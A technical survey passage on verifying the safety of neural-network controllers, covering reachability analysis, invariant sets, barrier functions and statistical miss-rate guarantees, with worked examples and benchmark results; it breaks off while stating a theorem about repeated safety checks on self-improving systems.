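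A spacecraft docking benchmark has a much larger starting box, about 36 metres wide in each direction. The spacecraft must keep below a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target. CORA's simulated runs look stable, but the reachable set it computes "explodes over time", so the verdict is unknown. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) note in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that no tool in the 2025 competition could certify the full starting region either.

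The controller also affects how easy it is to get a proof. For a robot that has to drive around an obstacle, the competition supplies two networks with the same architecture. CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting to verify the network with standard training, but only 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on whole sets of possible states instead of single points.

To test CLIPPER, Akinwande and colleagues reran the 2025 benchmarks that it supports, after replacing the continuous equations of motion with discrete steps. This gave 12 instances from nine systems. Four of the properties were false, and for these the researchers measured only how well each tool computed the reachable set. Of the other eight, CLIPPER certified six, CORA five and immrax three. No tool certified the docking spacecraft or a quadrotor. CORA proved the quadrotor property in the 2026 competition, using the original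 continuous equations, so the discrete-time failures on the quadrotor are probably false alarms.

CLIPPER was 3.5 to 1,000 times faster than two older tools that encode the problem as an exact search. But CORA was faster than CLIPPER on Unicycle and on both navigation networks, probably because CLIPPER outputs upright boxes, while CORA's shapes can tilt as the vehicle turns.

All of these systems have at most 12 state variables, and their networks take in a few numbers rather than camera images. Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) explain in *Bridging Dimensions* that closed-loop tools do not scale to inputs with thousands of dimensions. They instead train small networks to imitate the camera-based controller from the state alone, verify those networks, and widen the reachable sets by a statistical estimate of the difference between the small networks and the original controller. The result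 holds with high confidence, but the widened sets could still miss a violation.

### Alarms that were real collisions

Katz and colleagues checked properties of ACAS Xu that concern one pass through a network, for example that it commands a turn when an intruder is straight ahead. These properties do not prove that the aircraft avoids a collision. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) examined the whole encounter, with all 45 networks of the prototype. They assumed that the sensors are perfect, that the aircraft follows every command instantly and that the intruder flies in a straight line. A system that fails under such favourable conditions is unlikely to be safe in practice.

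Bak and Tran changed the system slightly so that they didn't have to bound the networks. They rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network. A small region then contains only finitely many possible inputs, so the tool can run the network on each one.

The tool searches backwards from every possible collision, defined as the aircraft coming within 500 feet (about 150 metres) of each other at the same altitude. For each group of collision states, it computes exactly where the aircraft would have been one second earlier under each of the five possible commands. It keeps only the states in which the network would have given that command, then repeats the step from those states. If no states remain, no encounter can end in those collision states. If the tool reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart,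 beyond the system's range, it has found a complete encounter that ends in a collision.

The method is exact for the rounded system, but an alarm could still be false for the original. Bak and Tran therefore replayed each alarm without rounding. If the aircraft did not collide, they made the grid finer and searched again. On the full range of speeds, the tool usually found an alarm within a minute, and the replays showed real collisions in the model. In one, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the network turned it back.

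Simulation would have missed many of these. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters, the number used in an earlier evaluation of the system. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. When they were approaching the same altitude, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none. Across all these simulations, the fastest aircraft carrying the system that collided was flying at 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

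Bak and Tran also proved that the rounded system is safe if the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. It applies to an aircraft that flies with the rounding built in, which Bak and Tran suggest as a possible route to certification. It does not apply to the original networks, because rounding can change a command, so an engineer who relied on the proof for those networks could miss a violation. The proof also covers only the idealised encounters and checks for collisions only once a second.

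### Repairing a controller after an alarm

When reachability analysis fails, an engineer has to change either the check or the controller. Changing only the last command before a collision may not be enough, because a robot that is already moving too fast cannot stop in time. Kresse and colleagues developed ReachECO, which uses the failed analysis to find an earlier point where a different command would help.

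ReachECO works on controllers that divide the state space into cells and give one fixed command in each. Within a cell, the command doesn't depend on the state, so the analysis has no link between them to lose. When a reachable set touches the unsafe states, ReachECO searches for another command at that step. If none works, it goes back a step and looks for a safe continuation that is one step longer. A solver then chooses commands for the affected cells that satisfy all these requirements together, staying close to the original controller where possible. ReachECO repeats the forward analysis on the result and returns either a certified controller or "unknown".

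On a task where a car must keep its distance from the car ahead, ReachECO repaired and certified all five controllers. Their average reward, the score used in training, rose from 2,434 to 3,861. When given the exact set of hopeless states in advance, ReachECO changed about 8% of the cells, while retraining the same kind of controller on the failures changed 97%.

ReachECO responds in the same way to a false alarm, because its only evidence of danger is an over-approximation. Kresse and colleagues describe a simulated car that had no violations in 1,000 test runs, but the reachability analysis raised an alarm at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, after which the controller passed. The test runs almost never entered some of these cells. Kresse and colleagues say the changes may have removed rare violations or may only have compensated for slack in the enclosures. The test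 runs cannot show which, since a controller that fails in 0.3% of runs still has about a 5% chance of passing 1,000 in a row.

The certificate still holds after a needless repair, because the new controller has passed a sound check and is safe in the model whether or not the old one was. A needless repair can worsen performance, since ReachECO may replace a good command with a more cautious one, but in the experiments this loss was small. One docking controller had no violations in testing, and ReachECO changed five of its cells without affecting its average reward. If the enclosures are too loose, however, ReachECO may find no repair that passes and return "unknown" for a controller that was already safe.

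Kresse and colleagues say they chose relatively coarse enclosures because these can be computed quickly on a graphics processor. If the analysis fails, an engineer who wants to keep a good controller unchanged could first repeat it with tighter enclosures.

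## Safe sets drawn from the inside

If reachability analysis proves a starting box safe for 50 steps, the robot may still hit a wall on the 51st. An *invariant set*, a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside, removes this time limit. The proof only has to show that every state in the set leads to a state in the set after one step, because the robot is then still inside after two steps, after three, and so on. If the set also contains no unsafe state, every run that starts in it stays safe forever.

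No method can decide unlimited safety for every controller, but a tool can still find an invariant set for a particular controller. If it finds none, it returns "unknown", because there may be a set it did not try.

A certified safe set has to lie inside the true one, which can be smaller than the set of positions that avoid the wall. Suppose the corridor floor slopes down towards both walls, which are one metre from the middle. Each step multiplies the robot's offset from the middle by 1.2, and steering can push it back by at most 0.1 metres. From an offset of 0.5, the strongest push takes the robot to $1.2 \times 0.5 - 0.1 = 0.5$, so it can stay there. From 0.6, even the strongest push takes it to 0.62, then 0.644, and it hits the wall on the ninth step. The true safe set therefore ends at 0.5. A check that certified every offset up to 0.6 would miss violations, while one that stopped at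 0.4 would only raise false alarms and would cover 80% of the true safe set.

### When caution removes all coverage

Now suppose the floor is level but slippery, and the controller is fixed. Each step changes the offset to

$$x' = 0.8x + w$$

where $w$ is an unpredictable slip of at most $W$ metres in either direction. The safe states are those with $|x| \le 1$. From the interval $|x| \le c$, the robot can get as far as $0.8c + W$ from the middle, so the interval is invariant if

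$$0.8c + W \le c, \quad\text{that is,}\quad c \ge 5W$$

With slips of up to 0.1 metres, the interval $|x| \le c$ is invariant for any $c$ of at least 0.5. The whole safe range is therefore invariant, and the check confirms that all of it is safe. The interval $|x| \le 0.4$ is not invariant, because a slip can take the robot from 0.4 to 0.42. Starting there is still safe, since the robot never leaves the safe range, so a tool that tested only the smaller interval would raise a false alarm.

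An engineer who has measured slips of up to 0.1 metres may want to assume a higher bound to be careful.

| Assumed bound on the slip | Smallest invariant interval | Share of the safe range certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (as measured) | $\lvert x\rvert \le 0.5$ | 100% |
| 0.2 (doubled) | $\lvert x\rvert \le 1$ | 100% |
| 0.25 (times 2.5) | $\lvert x\rvert \le 1.25$ | 0% |

Doubling the bound does not reduce coverage, but multiplying it by 2.5 removes all coverage. A tighter calculation would not restore any of it, because the result is already exact for the assumed bound. If the robot slipped 0.25 metres in the same direction at every step, it would go from the middle of the corridor to beyond one metre in eight steps. The false alarms come entirely from the assumed bound, so an engineer whose check certifies nothing should review the assumptions before using more computing time.

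The coverage disappears so suddenly because the guarantee has no time limit. With the same bound of 0.25, a time-limited check could still certify offsets of up to 0.76 as safe for three steps, 0.49 for five and 0.06 for seven.

Slack in the bounds on the network has the same effect as a slip. If the verifier can only place the next offset to within 0.05 metres, it must add that 0.05 to $W$. A real slip of 0.1, an allowance of 0.06 for sensor errors and a slack of 0.05 add up to 0.21, and with that total the verifier can certify nothing, although each of the three looks harmless on its own. Better bounds on the network would help in this case, since cutting the slack to 0.04 restores the whole range.

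### Bracketing the true safe set

Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, approximate the unknown true safe set from inside and outside. In their systems, the neural network is part of the plant model, and the command can be chosen freely. They seek the largest *controlled invariant set*, which contains every state from which some choice of commands keeps the system within its limits forever. On the sloping floor, this set is the interval $|x| \le 0.5$. Engineers use such sets in safety filters, which overrule a controller's command while the machine is running.

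For the inner approximation, the tool starts with all permitted states and divides them into boxes. It keeps a box if it can find one command that sends the whole box back into the current set, using an over-approximation of where the box lands. If there is no such command, it halves the box and tries again, and it discards boxes that still fail at the minimum size. Discarding a box can invalidate others whose commands led into it, so the tool repeats the process until the set stops changing, at which point it is invariant.

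There are infinitely many commands, but the tool needs to test only finitely many. Its bounds on the landing area shift in proportion to the command. The test result can change only when an edge of the landing area crosses an edge of one of the boxes in the set. These crossings divide the commands into a finite number of regions, and testing one command from each is enough.

For the outer approximation, the tool marks a box as lost if every permitted command takes it outside the limits or into boxes already marked as lost. It over-approximates the landing area here too. The extra area can therefore prevent the tool from certifying a safe box or marking a lost one, but it cannot cause the tool to misclassify a box. Boxes that are neither certified as safe nor marked as lost remain undetermined.

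If $C$ is the certified set and $U$ the undetermined one, the true safe set contains $C$ and lies inside $C \cup U$. This gives a lower limit on coverage:

$$\text{coverage} \ge \frac{\text{vol}(C)}{\text{vol}(C) + \text{vol}(U)}$$

If the tool certifies 70% of the permitted states, marks 20% as lost and leaves 10% undetermined, the coverage is at least 70/80, or 87.5%.

Ye and colleagues tried this on a car keeping to its lane. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car two metres, which leaves 75 centimetres on either side. A small network had learned the car's motion from a standard model. With steering of up to five degrees, computing the certified set took 0.35 seconds when the smallest boxes were 1/32 of the range wide, and 3.81 seconds when they were 1/1,024. Their second system, which a much larger network had learned, was a point moving through turbulent flow. Computing its certified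 set took 80 seconds when the smallest boxes were 1/1,024 of the range wide, and 34 minutes when they were 1/4,096.

In both cases the undetermined region shrank as the boxes got smaller. Ye and colleagues show this in plots but leave measuring the error to future work, so the minimum coverage is not yet known. Both systems have only two state variables. With six, even a resolution of 1/32 could produce about a billion boxes. The certificates hold for the learned models and do not account for how these differ from the original equations.

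### Barrier functions

A *barrier function* describes a safe set without listing boxes. It gives every state $x$ a number $B(x)$, and the states where this number is zero form a boundary that the system cannot cross outwards. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, use three conditions for a system that moves continuously, with its rate of change given by $\dot{x} = f(x)$:

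$$
\begin{aligned}
B(x) &> 0 && \text{for every unsafe state} \\
B(x) &\le 0 && \text{for every starting state} \\
\nabla B(x) \cdot f(x) &< 0 && \text{wherever } B(x) = 0
\end{aligned}
$$

The expression in the third line is the rate at which $B$ changes as the system moves. To get from a starting state to an unsafe one, the system would have to raise $B$ from zero or below to above zero. $B$ would have to rise through zero, but it is always falling when it equals zero, so the system cannot reach an unsafe state.

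Suppose the robot steers so that its offset from the middle shrinks at a rate equal to the offset, $\dot{x} = -x$. It starts within 0.3 metres of the middle, and the walls are one metre from the middle on either side. The function $B(x) = x^2 - 0.25$ is at least 0.75 at or beyond the walls and at most −0.16 at the start. It is zero at offsets of ±0.5, where it changes at a rate of $2x \cdot (-x) = -0.5$ as the robot moves. All three conditions hold, so the robot never hits a wall.

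This barrier certifies offsets of up to 0.5, half the range that is actually safe. The function $x^2 - 0.81$ is also a valid barrier and certifies 90% of that range. Both prove the same claim about the starting states, so a valid barrier can still leave many other safe states uncertified.

In a model that advances in discrete steps, the robot could cross the boundary without ever being on it. So the verifier has to prove, for every state inside the set, that the next state is also inside, as in the slippery corridor.

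When $B$ is itself a neural network, a verifier has to prove each condition for a whole region. The first condition requires a lower bound on $B$ over all unsafe states, and the second requires an upper bound over all starting states. The third is harder because the verifier first has to find where $B$ is zero, and this boundary can have a complicated shape.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues enclose the boundary by splitting the state space into pieces and dropping every piece in which they can prove that $B$ is never zero. The remaining pieces contain the whole boundary and some states near it. On each piece, they over-approximate both the gradient of $B$ and the system's motion, and use these to bound the rate of change of $B$. The extra states can cause a false alarm. Leaving out part of the boundary would be worse, because the system might leave the safe set through the part that wasn't checked.

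### Training until the proof succeeds

Earlier tools such as FOSSIL train a barrier on samples, pass it to a verifier and train again if the verifier finds a violation. Kranzlmüller and colleagues put the verifier's bounds into the training itself. Their loss, the number minimized in training, adds up how far the bounds fall short of the three conditions. Because the bounds are sound, a loss of zero proves that the barrier is valid, and no further check is needed.

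They tested the method on 13 systems with two to nine state variables, training ten times on each from different random starting weights. Every run produced a valid barrier, in an average of 0.5 to 19 seconds depending on the system. FOSSIL succeeded every time on ten of the systems, but in only 70% to 90% of runs on the other three. On a system with eight variables, FOSSIL took 48 seconds on average, compared with one second for the new method. But FOSSIL was faster on four of the 13 systems, including one where it took 0.1 seconds and the new method took 19.

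These success rates depend on choosing a suitable network for each system. In a separate experiment on a linear system with four variables, the simplest network succeeded in all 40 runs and the deepest in only 15. On a system with exponential terms, the simplest network failed in all 40 runs, while the deepest succeeded in nine out of ten runs with one way of splitting the state space and in none with two others. The successful runs prove that both systems are safe, so each failed run amounts to a false alarm. An engineer whose training fails should therefore try another network before concluding that the controller is unsafe.

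The loss doesn't reward a large safe set. Training stops as soon as the barrier separates the starting states from the unsafe ones, even if the resulting set leaves out many other safe states.

### Solvers with a tolerance

Tools can also pass the conditions to a solver such as dReal, which searches for values that satisfy a set of formulas. The formulas often contain sines or exponentials, for which there may be no exact method. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, dealt with this by allowing an error of a chosen size δ, on one side only. A *δ-complete* solver gives one of two answers:

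- "Unsatisfiable" means that the formulas have no solution.
- "δ-satisfiable" means that they have a solution if we loosen each of them by δ.

When only the loosened formulas have a solution, the solver may give either answer.

To check a safe set, an engineer uses the solver to search for a violation. In the slippery corridor, a violation is an offset of up to one metre and a permitted slip that together take the robot more than one metre from the middle. A result of "unsatisfiable" proves that the safe range is invariant. "δ-satisfiable" means only that the robot can get further than $1 - \delta$ metres from the middle, which may be a false alarm.

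A smaller δ confines these false alarms to cases closer to the boundary, but the solver usually takes longer. If slips are at most 0.19 metres, the robot gets no further than 0.99 metres, leaving a margin of one centimetre. The solver may raise a false alarm with a δ of 0.05, but with a δ of 0.005 it has to return "unsatisfiable", because even the loosened question has no solution. If slips can reach 0.2 metres, the robot can get to exactly one metre. The range is still invariant, but no positive δ guarantees a proof.

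The error is harmless only if the engineer asks whether a violation exists. If the question were whether a safe command exists, "δ-satisfiable" could mean that there is only an almost safe one, and treating that answer as a clearance could let a violation through.

### Sets that draw the system in

A verifier can use a *Lyapunov function* $V$ to prove that the robot returns to the middle as well as that it avoids the walls. The function is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and decreases at every step. If the verifier has proved this decrease for all states with $V(x) \le c$, those states form an invariant set. Engineers call a set from which the system always returns to its target a *region of attraction*.

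The condition is difficult to verify near the target. At the target itself $V$ stays at zero, so the decrease shrinks to nothing as the system approaches, and any slack in the bounds causes a false alarm. Li and colleagues allow a small tolerance instead. In one of their examples, the verifier has to prove that

$$V(x') < 0.9\,V(x) + 0.000001$$

The tolerance here acts like the slip in the slippery corridor. The set $V(x) \le c$ is invariant for any $c$ of at least 0.00001, as long as the set lies inside the box the verifier checked. The tolerance therefore leaves only a tiny region around the target where the system might keep moving.

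*Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems* (Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu, 2026) avoids the problem by certifying a small ellipsoid around the target with classical methods. A learned function then only has to decrease by at least a fixed amount $\varepsilon$ at each step outside the ellipsoid, for every permitted disturbance. This decrease ensures that the system reaches the ellipsoid in a limited number of steps.

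The researchers compared functions trained with and without the disturbance on three systems, including a model of two electrical machines with an uncertain coefficient and a rod whose pivot could be out of place by up to 4% of the rod's length. When they ignored the disturbance during verification, the functions trained without it certified larger regions. When they included it, those functions certified no region for the machines or the rod, while the functions trained with the disturbance passed verification on all three systems.

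As with the padded slip, allowing for a disturbance removed all coverage at once, but for a different reason. A slip of 0.25 metres left no safe states to find. The machines and the rod did have safe regions, which could be certified under the same disturbance with either the other learned functions or plain ellipsoids. These false alarms came from a badly fitting function and disappeared with a better one.

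Verification took between 16 and 43 seconds on a powerful graphics processor. For the rod with its disturbance, the proof took 43 seconds of a run lasting about 29 minutes. Simulating disturbed runs to produce training data, training the function and searching for the largest region that might pass took most of the rest. Errors in these earlier stages can make the region smaller, but they cannot make the verifier accept an unsafe one. Serry and colleagues compare the sizes of the regions only in plots.

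### Safe sets for a finished controller

A certification authority usually has to judge a controller as the manufacturer delivers it. Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, look for invariant sets without changing the controller. They use α,β-CROWN to prove that the controller and the plant together send every state in a box back into the same box.

Few systems have a box-shaped invariant set. For example, if the plant rotates the states by 45 degrees at each step, the corners of a square land outside the original square after one step, although a disc would stay in place. Song and colleagues therefore train a second network that bends the state space and can undo the bending exactly, so that a box in the bent space corresponds to a curved set in the original one. The verifier checks the controller, the plant and the bending together, so a badly trained second network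 can cause a failed proof but not a false one. Song and colleagues count a verifier result of "unknown" as a failure.

The method found an invariant set for all 45 controllers that Song and colleagues tried. The controllers were for a pendulum, a cart that balances a pole and an aircraft that takes off vertically. An existing method found none, but Song and colleagues had stopped it from adjusting the controller during the search, as it normally does. They also asked experts for their preferred set size. The last column of the table compares each set with the smallest upright box around it, based on median sizes and widths.

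| System | State variables | Experts' preferred size | Median certified size | Share of preferred size | Share of surrounding box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 1.8 | 1.307 | 73% | 51% |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 0.896 | 0.346 | 39% | 3% |
| Aircraft | 6 | 51.2 | 0.012 | 0.02% | 0.3% |

The aircraft's sets are wider than the experts asked for in three of the six directions, but they fill only about 0.3% of the box around them. Even a six-dimensional ball would fill 8%, so the sets must be thin and slanted, or strongly curved. Such shapes are plausible for an aircraft, which may be safe far to the right only when it is already moving left. But they would be awkward for an operator, because a slight change in one variable could take the aircraft out of the certified set.

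The size experts prefer may be larger or smaller than the true safe set, so a computed set's share of that size does not measure how much of the true safe set it covers. Song and colleagues point out that nobody knows the largest possible invariant set for these systems. The aircraft's sets may therefore be tiny because the controller is safe almost nowhere or because the method misses most of the safe states. An outer approximation like that of Ye and colleagues could help distinguish these cases, but they have demonstrated theirs only with two state variables.

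The proofs also cover only the moments when the controller acts. To cover the motion in between, an engineer has to widen the invariant set by a margin and check that the widened set contains no unsafe state. Song and colleagues suggest that this margin can be dropped in practice if the controller acts often enough, but the check could then miss a brief violation between two commands.

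## Checks learned from data and the rate of missed violations

Proofs of this kind need equations of motion that a verifier can bound. An engineer who has only a simulator or recorded runs can instead train a model to tell safe situations from unsafe ones. This works for almost any machine. But the model generalises from examples, so it may clear an unsafe situation that resembles the safe ones in its training data. The engineer can make such misses rarer by accepting more false alarms, and some methods also give an upper limit on the rate of misses.

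### Penalising misses more heavily

The simplest method is to train the model with unequal penalties for missed violations and false alarms. Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Active Sampling-Based Binary Verification of Dynamical Systems*, tried this on an adaptive controller, which adjusts itself to the machine while it runs. Two properties of the machine were uncertain, and the controller had to keep it within one unit of a reference path for 40 seconds. An existing certificate based on a Lyapunov function did not cover 35% of the safe combinations of these properties.

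Quindlen and colleagues laid a grid of 36,400 combinations over the possible range and simulated 250 of them to train a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points with a curved boundary. They picked 50 at random and the other 200 in batches of ten, mostly close to the classifier's current boundary. They then retrained the classifier with a penalty five times as high for calling an unsafe combination safe as for calling a safe one unsafe. The table gives the errors as shares of all combinations.

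| Penalty on a miss | Missed violations | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as for a false alarm | 1.30% | 1.28% | 2.58% |
| Five times as high | 0% | 9.50% | 9.50% |

The heavier penalty removed about 470 missed violations from the grid and added about 3,000 false alarms, or 6.3 for each miss removed. If a miss is only five times as bad as a false alarm, the original classifier does less harm, even though training used that same ratio. This can happen because the penalties apply to the 250 training points, most of which lie near the boundary, and not to the whole grid.

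Quindlen and colleagues could see that no misses remained because they knew the right answer for the whole grid, which an engineer normally would not. They also tested the classifier on a new random set as large as the training set and again found no misses. That test alone would be weak evidence, because a classifier that missed violations in 1.2% of all combinations, almost as many as before, would still pass it about 5% of the time. The researchers warn that it is always possible for a classifier of this kind to label an unsafe condition as safe.

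The method assumes that the training points cover the whole range and that the simulator behaves like the machine. The error rates, like a violation rate, give every combination equal weight, so errors will be more frequent on machines with properties near the boundary than on the grid as a whole.

### Fixing the miss rate first

An engineer may prefer to choose the *miss rate*, the share of unsafe cases that the check clears, and then clear as many safe cases as that rate allows. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out the best way to do this in 1933. Their rule compares how common a case $x$ is among safe cases with how common it is among unsafe ones:

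$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p_{\text{safe}}(x)}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(x)}$$

The check clears every case for which this ratio exceeds a threshold, set so that the check clears exactly the permitted share of unsafe cases. No other rule with the same miss rate clears more safe cases.

Suppose a model gives each situation of the corridor robot a safety score. The scores of unsafe situations follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of safe situations follow the same curve shifted up by $\Delta$. The ratio then rises with the score, so the best rule is to clear everything above some cut-off. For a miss rate of $\delta$, the share of safe situations that it clears is

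$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\delta) + \Delta\big)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of the standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

| Miss rate | Cut-off | Safe cases cleared, $\Delta = 2$ | Safe cases cleared, $\Delta = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 76% | 99.7% |
| 5% | 1.64 | 64% | 99% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 37% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 14% | 82% |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 4% | 61% |

With the curves two standard deviations apart, a check with a miss rate of 1% raises false alarms on 63% of safe cases, and one with a miss rate of 0.01% raises them on 96%. A miss rate of zero would need an infinitely high cut-off, which would clear nothing. Since the rule is already the best possible for this score, clearing more safe cases at the same miss rate requires a score that separates the two groups better.

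The Neyman–Pearson cut-off does not depend on how common violations are, which is an advantage over ordinary classifiers. If safe and unsafe cases were equally common and $\Delta$ were 2, a classifier that minimises total errors would put its cut-off at 1 and miss 16% of the unsafe cases. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018), a paper on text classification, has an example that fits these curves. When one class becomes twice as common as the other, the ordinary cut-off drops to 0.65 and the error rate for the rarer class rises to 25.7%, while the Neyman–Pearson cut-off does not change. With 99 safe cases for every unsafe one, the ordinary cut-off would drop to −1.3, and the classifier would miss 90% of the violations. An engineer who trains an ordinary classifier on runs of a good controller could easily end up with such a check.

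The miss rate changes if the unsafe cases themselves change. Suppose the robot moves to a building with glass pillars, where unsafe cases score one unit higher than before. A cut-off set for a 1% miss rate then misses 9% of them. A cut-off set for 0.01% misses 0.33%, which is still low but 33 times the rate the engineer chose.

In practice nobody knows the two curves, so the cut-off has to come from examples. Tong and colleagues introduced a method for this, the umbrella algorithm, in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016). The engineer keeps $n$ unsafe cases out of the training data, ranks them by score and uses the $k$-th lowest score as the cut-off. The probability that the true miss rate exceeds a chosen limit $\alpha$ is then at most

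$$v(k) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} (1-\alpha)^j \alpha^{\,n-j}$$

as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) set out in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*. The engineer picks the lowest rank for which this probability is acceptably small.

Even the highest rank, $k = n$, leaves a probability of $(1-\alpha)^n$ that the miss rate exceeds $\alpha$. To be 95% sure of a miss rate below 5%, the engineer therefore needs at least 59 unsafe cases, and with only 59 has to set the cut-off at the highest score among them. With 93 cases, the second-highest score is enough, so a single violation that looks unusually safe no longer determines the cut-off. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take about 30,000 unsafe cases. The cases also have to be independent, so 59 moments from a single crash do not count as 59 cases.

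### Thresholds from a few unsafe examples

Nineteen unsafe examples are enough for a 5% miss rate if the engineer accepts a weaker guarantee. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) presents a method with this guarantee for systems that warn of danger, such as driver assistance. A simulator predicts where the surrounding cars will go, and each situation's score is the predicted distance to the nearest car. The prediction may be wrong, so a situation with a high score can still be dangerous.

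Suppose the engineer has collected 19 situations that turned out to be dangerous, and sets the cut-off at the highest score among them. A new dangerous situation brings the total to 20 scores. If the new situation is of the same kind as the others, each of the 20 scores is equally likely to be the highest. The check misses the new situation only if its score is the highest, which has a probability of 1/20. In general, $N$ unsafe examples can give a miss rate of $1/(N+1)$ but no lower.

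This rate is an average over all the sets of 19 examples that the engineer might have collected. Once the cut-off is fixed, the true miss rate is fixed too. The probability that it exceeds 5% is $0.95^{19}$, or 38%, and the probability that it exceeds 10% is 13.5%. The umbrella algorithm with 59 cases also uses the highest unsafe score as its cut-off, but the larger sample reduces the probability of a miss rate above 5% to less than 5%.

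Luo and colleagues argue that an average is good enough for an individual driver, who will rarely be in more than one such situation. They concede that it is less reassuring for a company with a large fleet, because the misses may be correlated. They found little correlation in two real driving datasets. But a company that installs the same cut-off in every car also relies on one set of examples for its whole fleet. If that set happened to be unrepresentative and the true miss rate is 15%, every car has that miss rate.

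Conformal prediction gives no guarantee about false alarms. Even a random score satisfies the limit on misses, by raising an alarm in about 95% of safe situations on average. If the two bell curves are two standard deviations apart, a typical cut-off from 19 examples raises false alarms in about 42% of safe cases. Luo and colleagues report false-alarm rates below 1% in many of their experiments, but those rates depend on good predictions, and an engineer would have to measure them again for another system.

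Extra safe examples can reduce false alarms without affecting the limit on misses. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports a quadcopter experiment repeated 20 times, with 25 new unsafe flights each time. Using the accompanying safe flights as well led to fewer false alarms on 500 test flights, and the error guarantee still held. The method uses all 25 unsafe flights both to build the score and to set the cut-off, so the lowest miss rate it can guarantee is 1/26, or 3.8%. A random forest, a standard classifier made of many decision trees, needed ten of the flights set aside for the cut-off, so the lowest miss rate it could guarantee was 1/11, or 9.1%.

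The argument requires the old and new unsafe situations to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. This is weaker than independence. Several new situations from one drive may resemble each other, as long as each one on its own is exchangeable with the examples. Exchangeability fails if the examples come from dry roads and the car drives on ice. It can also fail when an engineer retrains the controller, because the new version may cause different unsafe situations.

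Examples of violations are hard to collect when the controller is good. If one run in a thousand ends in a violation, finding 19 takes about 19,000 runs. Searching near known violations would be quicker, but the examples would no longer be exchangeable with the violations that occur in use.

### Shrinking a learned safe set

A network can also learn the safe set itself. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a classical method, computes a value $V(x)$ for every state $x$. This value is the closest the machine will come to the unsafe region if it steers as well as possible, and states with $V(x) \le 0$ are unsafe. Computing $V$ on a grid becomes impractical beyond about five state variables, so the DeepReach tool trains a network to approximate it. The approximation, $\tilde V$, may be positive where $V$ is not, and its safe set then contains unsafe states.

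Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, correct for this by raising the level above which a state counts as safe. The learned function also implies a controller, which always steers towards higher values. If that controller hits an obstacle from a state that the network calls safe, the network was wrong about the state. The algorithm works as follows:

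1. Draw $N$ random states from the current safe set and simulate the controller from each.
2. If any run fails, find the failed state with the highest learned value and remove every state with that value or less.
3. Repeat with new samples until all $N$ runs succeed.

If the procedure found the worst error exactly, the remaining set would contain only safe states. It would still raise false alarms by leaving out many safe ones, because the worst error sets the cutoff for every state. A single failed state with a value of 0.3 removes all the states with lower values, including those on the other side of the room where the network was right. The procedure also raises a false alarm when it rejects a state from which this controller fails but a better one would succeed.

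Random samples may not include the worst error, so the actual guarantee is statistical. Lin and Bansal prove that if

$$N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + 1\right)$$

and the procedure stops because all $N$ runs succeeded, then with probability at least $1-\beta$, no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the remaining set is unsafe. They tried this on a simulated car that has to avoid a circle with a radius of 25 centimetres, after deliberately cutting the network's training to 8,000 rounds instead of the usual 100,000. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1% and $\beta$ at $10^{-16}$, each round of the correction needed 75,683 samples, about twice what the zero-failure bound behind ε-ProVe would require. It stopped after four rounds and had raised the level from zero to 0.37. If the value is read as a distance in metres, the network had promised a clearance of 37 centimetres on a run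 that ended in a collision.

Raising the confidence takes few extra samples, since the number needed depends on $\beta$ only through its logarithm, but each tenfold reduction in $\varepsilon$ takes ten times as many samples, as with ε-ProVe. The limit $\varepsilon$ is a share of the cleared states, whereas a miss rate is a share of the unsafe states. If 100 of 10,000 equally large regions are unsafe, a miss rate of 1% allows one miss on average, while an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1% allows almost ten.

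The guarantee assumes that the simulator is accurate, that the machine uses the same controller as in the simulations, and that it starts from states spread evenly over the cleared set. If it always starts within one particular hundredth of that set, up to 10% of those starting states could be unsafe. An engineer who knows where the machine will operate can avoid this by sampling from those states. Lin and Bansal later combined their sampling approach with conformal prediction in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023).

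### A theorem about repeated checks

A small miss rate adds up if the check has to make many decisions. This matters for a system that keeps changing its own controller, with a gate that accepts or rejects each change. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, a preprint, argues that a classifier cannot do this job indefinitely. Let $\delta_n$ be the gate's miss rate at step $n$, here the share of unsafe changes it accepts, and $\text{TPR}_n$ (true positive rate) the share of safe changes it accepts. Scrivens requires

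$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \delta_n < \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \text{TPR}_n = \infty$$

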